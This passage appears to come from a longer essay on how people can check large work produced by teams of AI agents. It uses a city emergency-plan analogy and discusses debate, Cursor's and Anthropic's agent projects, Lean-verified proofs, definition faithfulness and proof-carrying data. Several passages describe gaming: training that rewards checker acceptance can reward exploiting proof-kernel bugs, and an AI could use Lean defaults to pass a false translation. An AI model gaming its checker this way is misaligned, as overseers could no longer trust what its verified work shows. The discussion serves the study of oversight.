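Suppose people in the 30 poorest districts wait an average of 20 minutes longer for buses than people in the other districts. Each plan gives a reason, such as a narrow street or a distant depot. The opponent can quote the waiting times for District 75 and a richer district, but the defender will point to the narrow street.

Debate can settle the arithmetic. If the defender denies the 20-minute gap, the opponent can keep splitting the totals, as with the budget, until they disagree about one district's waiting time. Once that is settled, they would have to argue about whether the 30 reasons justify the gap.

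Barnes and Christiano had found arguments in which every claim was true but the overall impression was misleading, so they added another question to each round, asking which answer was better given that round's questions and answers. For the bus waits, the whole dispute is over that question. The official could read only 1,500 words (30 reasons of 50 words each) but would still have to make the difficult judgement.

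A threshold would help here, as it did with the survey of residents. Suppose the city calls the plan fair if at least 15 of the 30 delays are justified, and the defender says 25 are. If the true number is 14 or fewer, at least 11 of the defender's 25 claims are false, and five claims picked at random from the 25 will include a false one about 96 per cent of the time.

But the rule assumes that the unfairness consists of unjustified delays. The official may think each delay is reasonable on its own and still object that all 30 fall on the poorest districts. The defender's claims about individual delays would then all be true, so the opponent would have no false claim to point to.

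## Giving the check of the whole to a machine or another model

In a debate, the official still settles every dispute. The city could instead have a model read the whole emergency plan, compare the districts and decide whether the plan is sound.

The official would then need to know how far to trust that report. They could plant faults in a copy of the plan and count how many the model finds. If it finds 19 of 20 planted double bookings, it would probably find a real one too. But people can only plant the kinds of fault they have already thought of, so the official would learn little from this test about whether the model would notice the north bridge.

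### One gate for hundreds of workers

Cursor tried using a model as the checker on a much larger job. In January 2026, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that hundreds of Cursor's agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. An early version of the system had an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between the workers' changes. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a second report published the next month, says the integrator became a bottleneck because every change had to pass through it, leaving "hundreds of workers and one gate". Cursor tried giving the integrator different instructions, then removed it.

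A single integrator could not have kept up with the final system, which peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour. At one minute per change, it would have needed almost 17 hours to get through an hour's work at that rate, however good its judgement was. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe the same trouble in *Prove2Me* (2026), where they explain that some teams of agents that write mathematical proofs send every change through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck when the team is large.

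Without the integrator, workers merged their changes and settled conflicts themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring the code to be free of errors before every saved change. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Once Cursor dropped the rule, agents fixed errors soon after they appeared. Lin says that the error rate stayed small and steady, although the code was perhaps rarely error-free.

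Knowledge of the whole project now came from reports. A root planner was responsible for the entire job and could hand parts to subplanners, which could divide their parts again. Workers had no information about the larger system. When a worker finished, it sent its planner a report on its work and any concerns, surprises or departures from the plan. These reports are summaries, though, and a worker can't report a conflict with code it has never seen.

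Lin suggests that a system like this also needs an agent that regularly takes a snapshot of the code and cleans up the remaining errors before release. Cursor had removed the integration check from every change, and this step would bring it back at the end of the project.

Cursor never meant anyone outside the company to use the browser, and it expected imperfections. A city has to be stricter about a plan it may need tonight. The errors Lin mentions, such as typos, also tend to show up as soon as someone compiles the code, but there is no similar step that exposes two district plans relying on the same lanes of a bridge.

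People found some of the browser's larger faults only when they compared it with what they had wanted. The first version's design could not grow into a full browser. The agents also used outside software for parts they were supposed to write themselves, and paid too little attention to speed until Cursor set time limits. Lin blames the instructions for all these faults. A model that checked the browser against the same instructions might well have passed it.

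### Running the assembled work

People can run a program as well as read it, so a test can check how its parts behave together. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working version of Linux. The agents had no integrator or lead.

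At first the agents could divide the work easily, because there were hundreds of separate tests and each agent picked a different failing one. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that the agents could treat as correct. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the cause. This let different agents work on different bugs.

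Even when every file worked separately, some pairs still failed when the new compiler compiled both. To find these integration faults, Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps shrinking a failing set of files as long as it still fails.

A simple version shows how much work this can save. Suppose there are 1,000 files and a single bad pair.

1. Put the files in a fixed order. Compile the first 500 with the new compiler and the others with GCC.
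2. If the kernel works, try the first 750. If it fails, try the first 250. Keep halving the gap.
3. After about ten builds, this gives the shortest opening stretch of files that fails. The last file in that stretch must be one of the pair.
4. Keep that file, and search for its partner in the same way with about ten more builds.

Twenty builds replace separate tests of 499,500 pairs. For the city, 14 tests like these builds would be enough to find one clash among the 4,950 pairs of plans.

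But the method needs a test that reliably fails whenever the clashing parts are both present, and good substitutes for the parts left out. A single flood drill may miss the clash. The city also has no set of district plans that it knows to be sound and could use as substitutes, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the new plans. Carlini could use GCC because other programmers had already written a working compiler.

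People in this project had to judge the tests. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' surroundings, and says that the checker must be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The compiler passed 99 per cent of most test suites, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. It also still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. A test that checks only whether Linux runs would reveal neither fact. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done.

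### A proof of 13 million lines

A test covers only the cases somebody tries, while a proof can cover every case. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, the part that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had used Lean in August 2026 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By this theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Several mathematicians had checked an earlier version intensively for two months before a serious gap was found, and Wiles needed about a year to close it.

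The agents took 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, their proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. No mathematician has refereed the proof in the usual way, as stated in the project's own documentation.

A person who wants to rely on the proof can check much less. People wrote the one-line final statement before the agents began. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions behind ordinary mathematics in Lean. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement and added no other axioms. Beyond that, the reader has to trust the checker.

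### How the graph of statements kept the agents apart

The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, the platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues describe. It keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof and records which theorems depend on which.

An agent can prove a theorem using statements that nobody has proved yet. The platform then records that the theorem is true if those statements are. Each statement becomes a task that another agent can take on without looking at the theorem that depends on it. Once all of them are proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved, and this continues up to the final theorem. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so work in one part of the graph can't change what another part relies on.

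This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and its great advantage over the city's version is that a Lean proof can't depend on anything left unstated. Suppose the plan for District 8 had to include a Lean proof that everyone can leave within 40 minutes. The kernel would reject the proof until the branch wrote down that every lane of the north bridge carries traffic out of the city. Somebody else would then be given that condition to prove and would fail, because District 9 sends vehicles in. This would expose the implicit choice even if nobody had thought to look for it.

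Mistakes by the agents therefore wasted time but could not make the final theorem false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by working through a case that the first had only argued about in general terms. Without the counterexample, other agents might have spent hours on the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

The platform's "Proved" mark was only a local result, because the platform checks each proof against only the statements directly below it. After the last proof came in, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. It also planned to check that no chain of theorems led back to its own starting point. Such a loop would have the same problem as the two districts that each promise to lend equipment if the other does. The next day, the team built the entire proof as one project.

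A build from scratch takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. So Premise 4 was true of this integration check, but a machine did the work.

Keeping the agents apart also led to a lot of duplication. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean required changes to about a quarter of the proof files. This would matter to anyone who had to maintain the proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

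### Errors in a proof spread over 500 articles

The classification of finite simple groups is a better match for the city plan, because about 100 mathematicians wrote separate parts of its original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, had written 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

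The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

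A missing hypothesis is like one of the city's implicit choices. Suppose one author proves a result for odd numbers but forgets to say so, and another uses it for an even number. Someone who reads only the second article will see a correct use of a published theorem. Lean would expose the problem, because nobody could prove the first result as stated.

None of the errors overturned the classification. But the published proof had been in use for decades, and readers who worked through it article by article had not corrected all of its errors.

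### What the final statement means

With a proof checker, people must still read the final statement, and this can be hard. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers and powers, but many statements rest on long chains of definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists examined whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, though they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They had much less to judge than the whole proof, but the task still required a committee of experts.

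A correct proof can be useless if it relies on a careless definition. Suppose the city defines the plan's total cost as the sum of the costs in the district plans, and counts a missing cost as zero. If 20 average districts leave out their costs, the total falls from $56 million to $44.8 million. A program could then prove, without an error in any step, that the plan is within budget.

Lean itself uses default values like this; division by zero, for example, gives zero. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that an AI system could use such a default to get a false translation of a mathematical text past the checker. The paper also constructs a family of examples in which no program can always tell whether a number mentioned in the text exists, so no automatic translator can always settle what the text means.

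The study looked at OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the study found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper published with it. Someone who reads the paper is therefore not reading the proof that the computer checked. Anders Hansen, who led the study, still believes that the Lean version solves the problem.

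Such mismatches seem to be common when machines write both the statements and the proofs. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of the proved statements were faithful to their originals.

One bad definition can also mislead everyone who builds on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition at the end of a long definition. A later agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the definition, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents in this position often worked around the faulty statement and added more unfaithful statements that depended on it, so the whole chain had to be discarded. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which used a different proof assistant, the agent stated assumptions about a term before defining it. Those assumptions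 could have been used to derive a contradiction, though the finished proofs didn't do so, and only a review revealed the flaw.

Prove2Me limits how much people have to review. Before a project begins, a person approves the final goal, the definitions it needs and a few main steps, one statement at a time. A second AI agent translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without having seen the original text, and the person compares the translation with the original. The agents can then add thousands of intermediate theorems that nobody reviews. For the city, a person would read the definitions of "total cost" and "double booking" but not the calculations that use them.

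### A correct proof with 61 poor definitions

Definitions can also be bad without making a theorem false or changing its meaning. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had an agent prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in geometry. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a Lean proof. Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement themselves, using only definitions already in Lean's main library, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. After nine days of work, the agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines.

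One of the two, an expert in Lean, then reviewed the code as a possible addition to the library. The agent had made 62 definitions of its own, and the reviewer thought only one was done properly. One of the others just gave a new name to the statement that a number is less than a certain dimension. Another duplicated a construction already in the library, under a name that referred to three things unrelated to it. Many were too specific to be useful outside this proof.

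Agents then spent about two weeks responding to the review. They did well on requests with a clear end point, such as reorganising files or removing an unnecessary condition from a theorem. But their definitions did not noticeably improve, and they rarely found other problems of the same kind on their own. Ilin and Nugent suggest that experts concentrate on definitions and overall organisation and leave narrow repairs to agents.

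This is only one project, and agents may have improved since the spring. In November 2026 Axiom announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages in which many results share the same definitions. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, who wants those definitions "to not fight with each other". Hong, who is describing her own company's work, also says that the agents have learned some taste, at first from one of Axiom's experts.

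An overseer can rely on a checker to confirm only that the work satisfies the statement it is checked against. A checker could accept a proof of Grothendieck's theorem that is inconvenient to reuse. Similarly, a city plan could provably meet all four global constraints and still be too confusing for a duty officer to follow at three in the morning.

### Trust in the checker

A release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. The separate program that compares statements and axioms did not prevent this. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug but had an unrelated one. Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the bug in Lean, showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs.

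Kumar also used the discovery to produce a fake proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Claude and anyone else who reviewed the proof could find the trick. The post is about a bet on whether, within a year, a false proof will get past AI and human reviewers as well.

In September the developers fixed three more faults, which AI systems had helped find by attacking the kernel (Lean, 2026). Another Lean release note describes a false proof that nanoda also accepted.

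An agent that is honestly trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to stumble on such a bug. But training that rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof also rewards finding and exploiting one. The overseer therefore needs a checker that can withstand attack, and several independent checkers are safer than one.

Still, this part of the burden doesn't grow with the size of the work. Programmers can examine and repair the same kernel whether the proof has a thousand lines or 43 million. After a repair, anyone with enough computing power can recheck the old proofs.

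### Messages that carry proofs

Anyone who wants to repeat the full check of Fermat's Last Theorem needs all 13 million lines and a powerful computer. Cryptographers have a method, called proof-carrying data, that can keep the last check small for the machine too. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer introduced it in 2010. Every message comes with a short proof that it, and everything it was based on, followed an agreed rule.

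The city could use it to add up the budget.

1. District 1 sends District 2 its cost, with a proof that this is the cost in its plan.
2. District 2 adds its own cost and sends the total to District 3. The new proof shows that District 2 added correctly and that the message from District 1 came with a valid proof.
3. Each later district does the same.
4. District 100 sends the final total to the official, whose computer checks one proof.

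The last proof covers all hundred steps because each proof confirms that the one before it was valid. It also stays short no matter how many districts there are. The official learns that the plan costs $56 million and refuses to sign. The messages can also carry a fingerprint of the plans, which the official's computer compares with the final version to make sure the proof is about the right document.

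With the labelled tree of subtotals, the official had to rely on every district to check its own label and object if something was wrong. Here, a district that adds incorrectly can't produce a valid proof, so the official doesn't need to trust any of them. However, producing such a proof takes far more computing time than the addition itself.

The hard part is writing a rule that can be checked one step at a time, using only the incoming messages, the district's own plan and the outgoing message. "The total so far is under $50 million" can't be checked this way. Suppose District 90's plan costs $560,000 and the incoming message shows only that the previous total was under the limit. The new total is under the limit if the previous one was $49 million, but over it if the previous one was $49.8 million. The message therefore has to include the exact total, even though the official only wants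 to know whether it is under $50 million. Mathematicians often have the same difficulty with proofs by induction, where they must prove more than they need so that each step can support the next.

| Constraint | What each message must include | Rule for the next district |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost under $50 million | The exact total so far | Add this district's cost |
| Same evacuation threshold | The threshold | Use the same one |
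| No ambulance in two districts at once | Every booking so far | Make no booking that clashes, then add this district's bookings |
| Safe use of the north bridge | Unknown until someone thinks of the bridge | None yet |

The list of ambulance bookings grows to about 2,000 words by the end. The districts' computers have to pass it along, but the last district can send the official only a proof that no bookings clash.

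As with the ledger, the final proof can be valid even though the rule leaves out the north bridge. It can also be valid when the plans get a fact wrong. The proof can show that the total includes the price District 23 gives for its boats, but not that anyone will sell boats at that price. The city could require a purchasing officer to sign each price, but the officer would still have to look into every one, as with the engineer's signed answers.
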